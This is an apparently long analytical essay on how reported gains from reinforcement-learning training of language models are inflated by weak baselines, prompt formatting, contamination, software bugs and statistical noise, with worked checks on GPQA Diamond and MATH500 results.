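Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's baseline with Alibaba's published figures or the re-evaluation described above, but they did not re-test the trained models. A better test procedure might raise the trained models' scores too and leave the gains intact. Two of the papers contain enough detail to check this.

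### Case one: random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Rewards decided by a coin toss raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

Both gains are calculated from a baseline of 49.4%, but Hochlehnert's team measured 64.3% for the same untrained model. An appendix to *Spurious Rewards* shows how much the score depends on the prompt. The last column below is the accuracy divided by the readable share.

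| Prompt for the untrained model | Accuracy | Readable answers | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 | 63 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 | 77 |
| Hochlehnert's | 61.6 | 93.1 | 66 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's (another RL project) | 63.2 | 85.4 | 74 |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 | 82 |

The placeholder text added 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as random rewards did. Formatting explains only part of this gain. The "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default prompt but more correct ones, so it must also have changed how the model worked on the problems.

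Shao and colleagues then repeated the training with each of the five prompts. With three of them, including the default, the trained models reached similar scores. A better prompt therefore raised the score before training much more than the score after it. This largely answers the objection that a better prompt might raise both scores equally and leave the gain unchanged. The table below shows the gains recalculated against two higher baselines.

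| What training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain over 64.3% | Gain over 68.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct answers | 29.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| the model's most common answer | 27.1 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| selected wrong answers | 24.1 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| nothing (random) | 21.4 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| any answer in a box | 13.8 | −1.1 | −5.6 |

The last column is probably a little too strict, since it uses whichever of five prompts happened to score highest. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary by researchers at a chip company, made a similar correction and estimated gains of about 15 points from correct rewards and 5 from random ones. Correct rewards still help on any of these baselines, and more than random ones do.

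The Spurious Rewards team published the placeholder result themselves in their reply, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, and maintained that their findings hold across several prompts. They had never claimed that random rewards teach mathematics. Their explanation is that RL brings out habits the model already has, in this case writing Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Nathan Lambert, one of the team, goes further in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (Interconnects), accepting that much small-scale open research on RL is "to some extent about formatting".

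More frequent use of Python can't explain the whole gain. Before training, the model used code in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Raising the share to 90% at the same accuracies would lift the score from 49.4% to 57.6%, which is 8 of the 21 points gained. Clearer formatting and less repetition probably explain some of the rest. The team found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math models for avoiding repetition also raised their scores.

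Random rewards can strengthen behaviour that is already common because of how GRPO, the RL algorithm the team used, limits updates. GRPO typically keeps a token's probability within 20% of its earlier value in one round of updates. A token that starts at 0.5 can reach the limit in both directions, at 0.4 and 0.6. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The limit therefore restricts only decreases in that token's probability, so random rewards raise it on average.

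Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced this bias in a toy problem with two equally good options, where GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start. When Shao's team removed the limit, random rewards no longer helped on average, although individual runs varied widely and some ended with high scores. A gain in one training run could therefore come from the algorithm's drift rather than the reward.

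The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* acknowledges that amplifying a model's existing habit can raise scores without teaching new reasoning skills. It recommends testing RL methods on several model families and including a random-reward run as a control. The same control would be just as useful for claims about GPQA Diamond, because it would show how much of a gain can occur without information about correct answers.

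### Case two: one training example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by RL on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail, and separately on other single problems. (This is not the Wang who measured evaluation noise.) With the best single problem, the model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as with about 1,200 problems. Before this training, the model already gave the accurate answer to the sail problem, 12.7, in 58% of its attempts, although the answer key lists 12.8.

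Hochlehnert's team measured the untrained model at 51.7%, which would cut the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. Small changes also raised the model's score. Saving the same untrained model in 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised it from 36.0% to 39.6%. In another experiment, the team trained the model for 20 steps with no reward for answers, only a term that encourages more varied output, and it reached 63.4%.

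To answer the formatting objection, Wang and colleagues trained models with a reward for any answer the program could read, right or wrong. Their revised abstract reports gains beyond this format correction of 8.6 points on MATH500 and 7.0 points on the average of six mathematics tests. Format correction therefore accounts for 29 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH500. They also found that it explains a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full set, so the problem is not limited to one-example training.

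Even the remaining 8.6 points are somewhat uncertain. The team saved the model every 20 steps over 2,000 steps, then chose which of the 100 versions to report by its average score on the same six tests.

The paper also claims transfer beyond mathematics. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science that usually has four options, training on the best single example raised the score from 30.2% to 33.4%. On the easier ARC-Easy, the same training raised the score from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. A starting score of 30% is close to guessing, and the team did not report a format-only control for these tests, so the results can't distinguish better science reasoning from a better habit of choosing an option.

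### Memorised questions

A model may also have been trained on the test questions. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving models the first 60% of each question and asking them to continue. The table gives the percentage of questions whose missing text the model reproduced exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
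| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, released after the Qwen2.5 models, it scored 2.0%. Its pre-training data almost certainly included many of the older questions, some with solutions.

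To see what RL does on clean questions, the team generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained on 700 problems of each length. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, so RL did more than make the model's existing good answers more frequent.

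Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards raise MATH500 scores by helping the model retrieve memorised answers. They found that responses before and after this training overlapped much more on MATH500 than on the arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards* offers some evidence against pure memorisation. The model wrote code but gave a wrong answer when asked to write 999 in base six. When the researchers changed the number to 1,000, it wrote similar code and got the answer right. When they retold the question as a story about counting objects, it stopped using code. The model's use of code seems to depend on familiar wording, even where the answer isn't memorised.

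The arithmetic test differs from MATH500 in more than its lack of contamination. Its answers are long decimals, and the team had to replace the right-or-wrong reward with partial credit for close answers. Random rewards might fail there because the task is harder, or because none of the model's existing tendencies help with it.

Contamination can't explain all gains from ordinary RL either. On Minerva, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost no truncated questions, Hochlehnert's team found that RL roughly doubled the model's score, from 17.3% to about 34%. On AIME 2025, which is also uncontaminated, LIMR and Oat-Zero gained nothing. The measured gains therefore differ even between uncontaminated tests. Wu's test would be easy to run on GPQA Diamond, which is not among the six benchmarks in the table.

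Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, offer a broader explanation. They tested several surprising claims about RL across different models and types of task, including that one example can replace a data set and that rewards need not be accurate. These claims held mostly where the model already had a high pass@k on the task before RL training, which the team calls strong model-task alignment. Where alignment was weak, the unusual methods taught the models little, but standard RL still worked.

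This fits both earlier cases, since Qwen2.5-Math already had the habits and knowledge needed for MATH500. But a high pass@k doesn't show where the ability came from, because a model that has memorised the answers will also score highly. Pass@k doesn't work on a four-option test, where a model can score highly mostly by guessing repeatedly.

### Software bugs in the rival method

A baseline can also be too low because its training went wrong. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) investigated methods that blend SFT and RL in a single stage. Earlier papers reported that these methods beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL, but many of those papers had measured their SFT baselines using software with two bugs.

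The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, DeepSpeed splits each batch of examples into smaller parts, calculates how the model should change for each part, and adds up the results before updating the model. In one memory-saving mode, the update used only the first part's result, so the model learned from a fraction of its data and no error message appeared.

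The other bug averaged the parts' errors without weighting them by length, which gave short parts far too much weight. If one part has 100 tokens with an average error of 2 and another has 1,000 tokens with an average error of 1, the correct overall average is 1,200/1,100, or about 1.09, but the software would calculate 1.5.

After SFT with both the length bug and the DeepSpeed bug, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3% on five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro. Fixing the length bug alone raised the average to 49.1%, fixing the DeepSpeed bug alone raised it to 53.4%, and fixing both raised it to 54.0%. Separate software without either bug gave 53.8%, which is strong evidence that the fixes were correct. The blended methods ran on software without the DeepSpeed bug, so the bug had lowered only the scores of the methods they were compared with.

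On six mathematics tests, correctly run SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0%, while the best published result for a blended method was SRFT's 53.2%. SRFT's own SFT baseline was trained with different settings, including a learning rate ten times lower and batches twice as large. Limozin's team found that together these settings lowered the baseline's score by 5.5 points.

The correction did not produce a lead on GPQA Diamond.

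| Method | GPQA Diamond | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct SFT | 24.6 | average of three training runs |
| Correct SFT, then RL | 40.6 | average of three training runs |
| LUFFY (blended) | 41.8 | re-run by Limozin's team |
| LUFFY | 39.9 | original paper |
| ReLIFT (blended) | 36.7 | re-run by Limozin's team |
| ReLIFT | 43.1 | original paper |
| SRFT (blended) | 46.4 | original paper |

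The two scores for ReLIFT differ by 6.4 points, more than most of the gaps between methods. Each re-run used one training seed, and the protocol takes a single answer per GPQA Diamond question. We therefore can't use the table to rank the blended methods or to show that any of them transfers better to science than the corrected baseline.

The 16-point rise from mathematics RL is too large to be sampling noise, but the starting score was at the level of random guessing. The evaluation allowed 8,192 tokens per answer. After SFT, the model's answers to its mathematics training problems averaged about 5,000 tokens, and RL gradually shortened them to about 3,700. Some of the improvement in science may therefore come from finishing more answers within the limit. Counting the unfinished answers would show whether it does.

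Limozin and colleagues re-ran only two of the five blended methods and could not confirm the SFT settings behind two of them. They also point out that blended training might still help if it began from a properly trained SFT model. DeepSpeed had contained the bug since September 2024, so any SFT result from the affected mode after that date may be too low, which could distort other comparisons of SFT with RL.

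### Developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond measurements with published scores for eight developers' models. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. The eighth, for Mistral Large, came from an outside evaluator, and Mistral had endorsed it.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
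| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference between the published and re-evaluated scores by its standard error, found that none was statistically significant, and concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The check rules out gross exaggeration, and it is reassuring that the scores were so close given how much evaluation settings can affect them.

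However, the test was unlikely to detect a small exaggeration. Epoch AI estimates a standard error of 2.7 points, so a published score has to differ from the re-evaluated one by at least 5.3 points to count as significant. The test would detect a true inflation of 2 points only about one time in nine, and the inflation would have to be 7.6 points for the chance of detection to reach the usual 80%.

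The standard error is also unsuitable for this comparison because it includes data noise, as if the developer and Epoch AI had drawn different questions. Both used the same 198 questions, so their scores can differ only because of prediction noise and differences in set-up. If both sides had averaged 16 passes, and single passes varied by 2.3 points as they did for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, the standard error of the difference would be 0.8 points. Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 2.8 points would then be clearly significant. With only one pass on each side, the standard error would be 3.3 points and the gap would not be significant. Epoch AI's table doesn't give the number of passes, so readers can't tell which calculation applies.

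Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and at least six would be higher by chance about one time in seven. On average, the published scores are 0.7 points higher. Pooling the eight results with the published standard errors gives a 95% interval of about −1.2 to +2.5 points for this difference, which does not rule out an average inflation of 2 points.

The check also covers only finished models, one per developer; Epoch AI did not test any model before its reasoning training. A company benefits from a high final score, but in a paper about a training method, a low baseline increases the reported improvement just as much as a high final score does.

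## Small gains in method papers, worked through

Papers that propose a new training method often include a short table of results outside mathematics, usually with GPQA Diamond among them. Four such papers trained small models by RL and cited their GPQA Diamond results as evidence of generalisation. They illustrate how strong a conclusion a small gain can support.

*Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes DARS, which samples more training attempts for problems that the model finds hard. DATPO (Yu and colleagues, described in the background section) does the same but grows the extra attempts as branches of earlier ones. *Reasoning or Memorization? Direction-Aware Diversity Exploration in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026; not the similarly titled paper by Wu and colleagues) proposes DiRL, which rewards varied answers only when the model's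 internal activations look more like reasoning than factual recall. These three teams trained on mathematics. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained on questions about scientific documents and used a second language model to mark each answer against a checklist.

### One set of assumptions for four papers

None of the four papers reports question-level results for GPQA, so any estimate of the noise needs assumptions. Suppose that each model's prediction variance is 0.12, and that the gap between two models' success probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. With k answers per question, the standard error of a difference on Diamond is then

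SE = √((0.15² + 2 × 0.12/k)/198)

Without the 0.15², the standard error applies only to claims about these 198 questions. Each row of the table compares a new method with its strongest rival, except the last, which compares it with the model before training.

| Method and model size | Scores compared | Gain in questions | Answers per question | SE, these questions only | SE, similar questions | Gain divided by the last SE |
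|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARS, 1.5 billion | 28.5 → 29.3 | 1.6 | 64 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| DARS, 7 billion | 38.5 → 39.6 | 2.2 | 64 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| DATPO, 3 billion | 26.1 → 28.5 | 4.8 | 8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| DATPO, 4 billion | 38.4 → 39.6 | 2.4 | 8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| DiRL, 1.7 billion | 23.2 → 25.8 | 5 | probably 1 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| DiRL, 4 billion | 35.9 → 39.9 | 8 | probably 1 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
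| Rubric-grounded RL, 8 billion | 24.2 → 32.3 | 16 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Only the last gain passes the usual threshold of 1.96. The assumptions could make the standard errors too small or too large. The 64-pass data from Sun and colleagues imply a prediction variance of about 0.2 for small models, which would make every standard error larger. But the gap between related models may vary less than assumed. With a standard deviation of 0.05, which Wang's data imply for versions of one model on programming tasks, the 7-billion-parameter DARS gain would be 2.0 standard errors instead of 1.0.

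### A precise score with an uncertain cause

The DARS comparison uses 64 answers per question, which makes it precise for these 198 questions. The gain of 1.1 points is 2.5 times the prediction noise, so the new 7-billion-parameter model is probably slightly better on this test. It is much less certain that the model would also be better on another 198 questions of the same kind.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the core mechanism of DARS, the extra attempts at hard problems, and suggest that it can transfer to other domains. But they also tested DARS on its own, and it scored 28.4% and 38.6%, almost the same as the baselines. The improvement appeared only in the version that also raised the batch size from 128 problems to 3,072 and the learning rate fivefold. The team had trained models with the larger batch alone for the mathematics comparison but did not report those models'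 GPQA scores, so the gain may have nothing to do with the extra attempts at hard problems.

The same table contains much better evidence of transfer to code. On HumanEval, the full method raised the average score from 41.1% to 49.5% for the smaller model and from 63.2% to 68.3% for the larger one. Under the same assumptions, these gains are 6.6 and 4.0 standard errors. Again, DARS without the larger batch changed the scores by half a point or less.

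The table has no untrained model, so it can only show whether one recipe for mathematics training transfers better than another.

### How strong was the rival?

DATPO led on GPQA Diamond. On the MMLU-Pro sample, it scored 0.1 points below the best of the four other methods with the smaller model and 0.4 points above the best with the larger one. Yu and colleagues concluded that improvements in mathematical reasoning "successfully generalize". The standard error of the MMLU-Pro differences is about 1.0 point, so two equally good methods could easily produce differences this small.

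Comparing a method with the best of several rivals is a strict test, however, because the highest of four noisy scores is probably a lucky one. If the four rivals were equally good, the highest score would be about 1.2 points above their true level on Diamond. DATPO leads the rivals' average by 2.9 and 2.3 points on Diamond and by 0.6 and 1.4 points on MMLU-Pro. The Diamond leads are 2.2 and 1.8 standard errors, before allowing for chance variation in training. This is reasonable evidence that DATPO does better than a typical rival but little evidence that it does better than the best one.

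The DiRL result depends even more on the rivals. Xia and colleagues do not give the number of answers per question for GPQA, but the scores suggest it was one. A single pass over Diamond can only yield a multiple of 1/198, and nine of the paper's ten GPQA scores fit such a multiple after rounding, including all four in the table above (46, 51, 71 and 79 correct answers). Only about one in five scores with one decimal place would fit by accident, so the probability of nine accidental fits in ten is a few in a million. The exception, 22.5%, may be a typing error.

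If these scores come from single passes, the larger model's lead of 4.0 points means eight more correct answers. Under the assumptions above, the two models would disagree on about 52 questions, with the larger model right on 30 and the smaller on 22. Tossing a fair coin 52 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in three.

G2RL was the strongest of the methods DiRL was compared with. It rewards correct answers that would change the model differently from the other correct answers. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced G2RL in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* and tested it against the same other methods, with the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and the same 7,500 MATH training problems. Two members of the DiRL team also worked on G2RL.

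| Training method | GPQA, Liang | GPQA, Xia | MMLU-Pro, Liang | MMLU-Pro, Xia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (standard RL) | 37.2 | 32.3 | 56.2 | 52.7 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 37.8 | 32.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| EVOL-RL | 37.4 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| G2RL | 38.7 | 35.9 | 58.5 | 54.1 |
| DiRL | – | 39.9 | – | 58.3 |

Every rival scored 2.8 to 5.0 points lower on GPQA in the DiRL paper than in the G2RL paper, a gap about as large as the claimed gain. Liang's team does not say which GPQA set it used, so part of this gap could come from different questions. On MMLU-Pro, DiRL scored slightly below G2RL's originally published result. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so chance can't explain the gaps of 3.5 to 4.4 points between the papers. The papers agree more closely on mathematics, where standard GRPO scored 76.9% on MATH500 in one and 77.4% in the other.

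Something in the set-up must therefore have lowered the rivals' scores outside mathematics. The comparison is still fair if DiRL's scores fell by the same amount, but if only the rivals were affected, most of the gain comes from a low baseline. Testing the untrained model with both set-ups would help to show which is true, but neither paper gives that model's GPQA score.

Yu's experiment adds a third measurement with the same base model and 12,000 MATH problems. On GPQA, the three GRPO baselines scored 32.3%, 35.9% and 37.2%, and the corresponding new methods, which work quite differently, scored 39.9%, 39.6% and 38.7%. The gains over GRPO vary from 1.5 to 7.6 points, mainly because the baselines differ.

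The MMLU-Pro comparison is also flawed because DiRL was tuned partly on the test's own questions, while the competing methods were not. Xia's team used MMLU-Pro questions, though not their answers, to find the direction in the model's activations that separates reasoning from recall. They did not use GPQA questions for this step.

### Baselines at chance

For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, DiRL scored 25.8% and the four alternatives scored between 22.5% and 23.2%. Random guessing gives 49.5 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1. DiRL's 51 correct answers and the alternatives' 45 or 46 are all within one standard deviation of that average. These scores are therefore no evidence that any of the five models did better than guessing, or that DiRL improved science ability.

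The rubric-grounded model also started at chance, but its score rose much further. Bhattarai and colleagues report these results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with one answer per question.

| Test | Before | After | Gain | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.53 | 85.44 | 0.91 | 1,115 → 1,127 of 1,319 |
| MATH | 50.06 | 52.88 | 2.82 | |
| GPQA Main | 25.22 | 33.93 | 8.71 | 113 → 152 of 448 |
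| GPQA Diamond | 24.24 | 32.32 | 8.08 | 48 → 64 of 198 |

Pairing does little to reduce the noise for models that score close to chance, so it is safer to treat the two scores as independent. The standard error of the difference is then 4.5 points on Diamond and 3.0 on the main set, which makes the gains 1.8 and 2.9 standard errors.

All 198 Diamond questions belong to the main set, so the second result largely repeats the first, and combining the two into about 3.3 standard errors would overstate the evidence. The right figure for the whole experiment is the main set's 2.9 standard errors. If the same answers counted towards both scores, the other 250 questions went from 65 correct answers to 88, a gain of 9.2 points or 2.2 standard errors. The paper's average gain of 5.13 points over four tests also counts the Diamond questions twice. Without the Diamond row, the average is 4.15.

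The rise in the score is therefore probably real, but its cause is uncertain. The untrained model solved half of the MATH problems and 85% of the GSM8K problems, yet did no better than guessing on GPQA. It may have lacked the scientific knowledge, or it may have had trouble with the multiple-choice format. The paper describes its method only as "the standard multiple-choice accuracy protocol", so it is unclear whether the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Counting unreadable answers and checking how often the model picked each letter before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

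The team describes the four tests as "not derived from the training corpus". This makes them held out, but GPQA is not out-of-domain for a model trained on 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The team also trained a model by SFT on questions and answers from the same documents, but compared it with the RL model only on the checklist task. The SFT model's GPQA score would show whether RL contributed anything beyond further training on scientific material.

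Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. They report no confidence intervals or results from repeated seeds, and describe the gains as evidence from a single run.

### The best of several candidates

Suppose a team trains five equally good variants of a method, tests each once on Diamond, and reports the best score. With a prediction variance of 0.12, a single pass has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The highest of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean, so even without any cheating, the reported variant looks on average 2.9 points better than it is. The table gives the expected excess in points.

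| Equally good candidates | 1 answer per question | 8 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

These figures include only prediction noise. The top-scoring variant may also happen to suit these 198 questions, and sampling more answers per question doesn't remove that advantage. If the gaps between variants have a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the best of five variants, with 64 answers per question, would score about 1 point higher on these questions than on new ones.

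Selection inflates a score only if the choice and the report use the same test, or tests that share the same luck. Yu's team compared five rules for placing branches, six settings of the reward for diversity and four models for measuring it, all on MATH500. Its MATH500 score may therefore be somewhat flattering, but its GPQA score should be largely free of this bias. Xia's team tried nine combinations of two reward settings on AIME 2025, adopted the one that did best, and then listed AIME 2025 among its main results. (An appendix gives a different value for the settings, so it isn't clear which models the tables describe.)

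The same problem arises when a team chooses which checkpoint of a model to report. Bhattarai and colleagues chose theirs by its reward on held-out checklist questions, which is good practice because GPQA had no influence on the choice. Yang and colleagues took the checkpoint with the best pass@1 in mathematics for the baselines, but for DARS they took the one with the best pass@128 among those that exceeded the baseline's pass@1.

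The choice affects their mathematics results. The 1.5-billion-parameter baseline scored 49.6% at its chosen checkpoint and averaged 48.8% over its last three. The model with only the larger batch scored 51.5% at its chosen checkpoint and averaged 51.4% over its last three. The gap between the two models was therefore 1.9 points at the chosen checkpoints and 2.6 points using the averages. The difference of 0.7 points is almost two thirds of the DARS gain on GPQA Diamond.

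Selection also happens at publication. With single passes, a gain must exceed about 7 points to be significant. Suppose many teams test methods whose true gain is 2 points. The few that get a significant result will report a gain at least three and a half times the true one, and readers who see only those papers will greatly overestimate the methods.

### Luck in training

All the standard errors so far treat the trained models as fixed. A claim about a method also has to allow for variation between training runs, and none of the four papers reports GPQA scores from repeated runs. If the scores from repeated runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points from this variation alone. Detecting a true gain of 1.1 points 80% of the time would then take about 13 training runs of each method, even with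 unlimited answers per question.

The 1-point figure is only an illustration, but it is close to the 1.2 points of variation (including sampling noise) that Ren and colleagues found across seeds of an SFT recipe.

Testing several checkpoints from the end of a single run may be a way to estimate this noise with less compute. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Signal and Noise* for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained 20 models with about a billion parameters each, ten with different random starting weights and ten with the data in different orders. Tests whose scores varied more between runs also tended to vary more over the last checkpoints of a single run. Across tests, the variation over the last checkpoints accounted for 82% of the variance in noise from starting weights and 86% of the variance in noise from data order.

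This relation shows which tests are noisy, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of variation are equal, and it may not hold for RL. A method paper limited to one run could still report the spread of scores across its last five or ten checkpoints, which requires no further training.

To choose tests, Heineman and colleagues also propose dividing the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models by the standard deviation of one model's scores over its final checkpoints. Tests with a higher ratio more often ranked small models in the same order as large ones trained on the same data. The ratio explained about 63% of the variation between tests in how often these rankings agreed, while neither the gap nor the standard deviation predicted agreement well alone.

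Among Yu's five trained 4-billion-parameter models, the gap between the best and worst scores on Diamond is 3.7 points. Under the assumptions above, each model's score has noise of about 1.15 points, so the gap is 3.2 times the noise. Five equally good models would show a gap of 2.3 times the noise on average by chance. Diamond is therefore poorly suited to ranking training methods of this kind, even with eight answers per question.

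Another approach is to reduce the noise in the model itself. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) averages the weights of the last few checkpoints into one model and scores it by pass@16. It measures how steadily scores rise during a long pre-training run, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher. On MATH, the correlation rose from 0.79 with single checkpoints and single answers to 0.90 with averaged checkpoints and pass@16. On HumanEval, it rose from 0.38 to 0.63.

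Averaging checkpoints could also help in studies of reasoning training, if it is done the same way for every method. But the merged model is a new model, so its score may differ from the typical score of the checkpoints that went into it.

The case for pass@k is weaker. According to the *MaP* paper, estimating pass@k from n answers to a question with success probability p gives a variance of about

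k²(1 − p)^(2(k − 1)) × p(1 − p)/n

The part before the multiplication sign is the square of the rate at which pass@k changes with p. When this rate reduces the noise, it also reduces the response to a small improvement by the same factor, so the improvement is no easier to detect on that question. Pass@k can still help on a whole test by giving more weight to hard questions, but on Diamond it mostly rewards guessing, as the section on pass@k explains.

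### Several tests at once

Method papers usually report several tests, which makes a lucky result more likely. If a method has no effect and a team checks it on four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 19%. With ten tests it is 40%.

Holm's method, a simple correction for multiple comparisons, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest of m values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first value above its threshold. The calculation has to include every comparison the team made, even those it left out of the paper.

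*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about a free Python library of the same name, shows the effect on published MMLU scores for nine models, which allow 36 comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, although the test has 14,042 questions. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. All three gaps would have been significant at the 5% level without the correction. Only total scores were available, so the analysis couldn't pair the models' answers. A paired analysis might separate some of these models.

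The library can run this paired analysis on a table with one row per question and model. It calculates the interval for a difference, tests its significance, and can treat repeated answers to a question as one group instead of independent observations. It also estimates how many questions a planned comparison needs. Method papers rarely publish such a table, which makes it hard for readers to run the analysis themselves.

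Several small gains in the same direction can add up to good evidence, depending on how independent their errors are. Suppose a method gains one standard error on each of four tests. If the errors are independent, the combined gain is 2.0 standard errors. If they have a correlation of 0.5, it is only 1.3, and if they are perfectly correlated, it stays at 1.0. Tests of one trained model are all affected by chance variation in its training and by any improvement in how it states its answers.

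DiRL scored highest of five methods in all four columns of its results outside mathematics (two tests at two model sizes). If the methods were equally good and the columns independent, a given method would have a one in 625 chance of leading all four. If the two tests always had the same winner at a given model size, the chance would be one in 25. This consistency is better evidence than either GPQA gain alone, but it can't rule out a shared fault, such as a set-up that lowered the rivals' scores at both sizes.

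### How to read a reported gain

A reader can check most results of this kind in a few minutes by following the steps below in order. The example is the original G2RL result. Liang and colleagues reported that G2RL scored 38.7% on GPQA and its best rival scored 37.8%, and concluded that G2RL improves generalisation beyond mathematics.

1. **Convert the points to questions.** One Diamond question is worth about 0.5 points. If the test was Diamond, the gain of 0.9 points amounts to fewer than two questions.

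2. **Find the number of answers per question.** Liang's team reports pass@32, which needs at least 32 answers. If its pass@1 averages all of them, the prediction noise in the difference is about 0.6 points. When a paper gives no number, multiplying each score by 1.98 can show whether it came from a single pass. This is also the moment to set aside pass@k. The team cites a pass@16 of 89.2% as a sign of better coverage, but a blind guesser would reach 99%.

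3. **Check the baseline.** It should be clearly above 25%, and it should be close to what other papers report for the same model and method. The rivals here pass both checks, and standard GRPO scored higher than in either of the other two papers that used this base model. But there is no score for the untrained model, so the result concerns the choice of RL method and not the effect of mathematics training.

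4. **Look for paired errors and repeated training runs.** The paper has neither for GPQA. Under the assumptions used above, the standard error is 1.2 points with 32 answers per question, and the gain is 0.7 standard errors. Luck in training would come on top of that.

5. **Ask what a null result could have missed.** The smallest true gain that this comparison would detect 80% of the time is about 3.4 points. If the two methods had tied, a real advantage of 2 points would have remained quite possible. This applies equally to the version of DARS without the larger batch. Its 0.1-point gain at 7 billion parameters has a 95% interval from about −2.2 to +2.4 points, so it doesn't show that extra attempts at hard problems fail to transfer.

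The same steps can be used to find better evidence elsewhere in a paper. On MMLU-Pro, G2RL led its best rival by 1.3 points. With about 12,000 questions, the standard error is below 0.5 points even with one answer per question, so the lead is about 2.8 standard errors. Part of the lead may come from the test's mathematics questions, and a breakdown by subject would show how much remains in other subjects.
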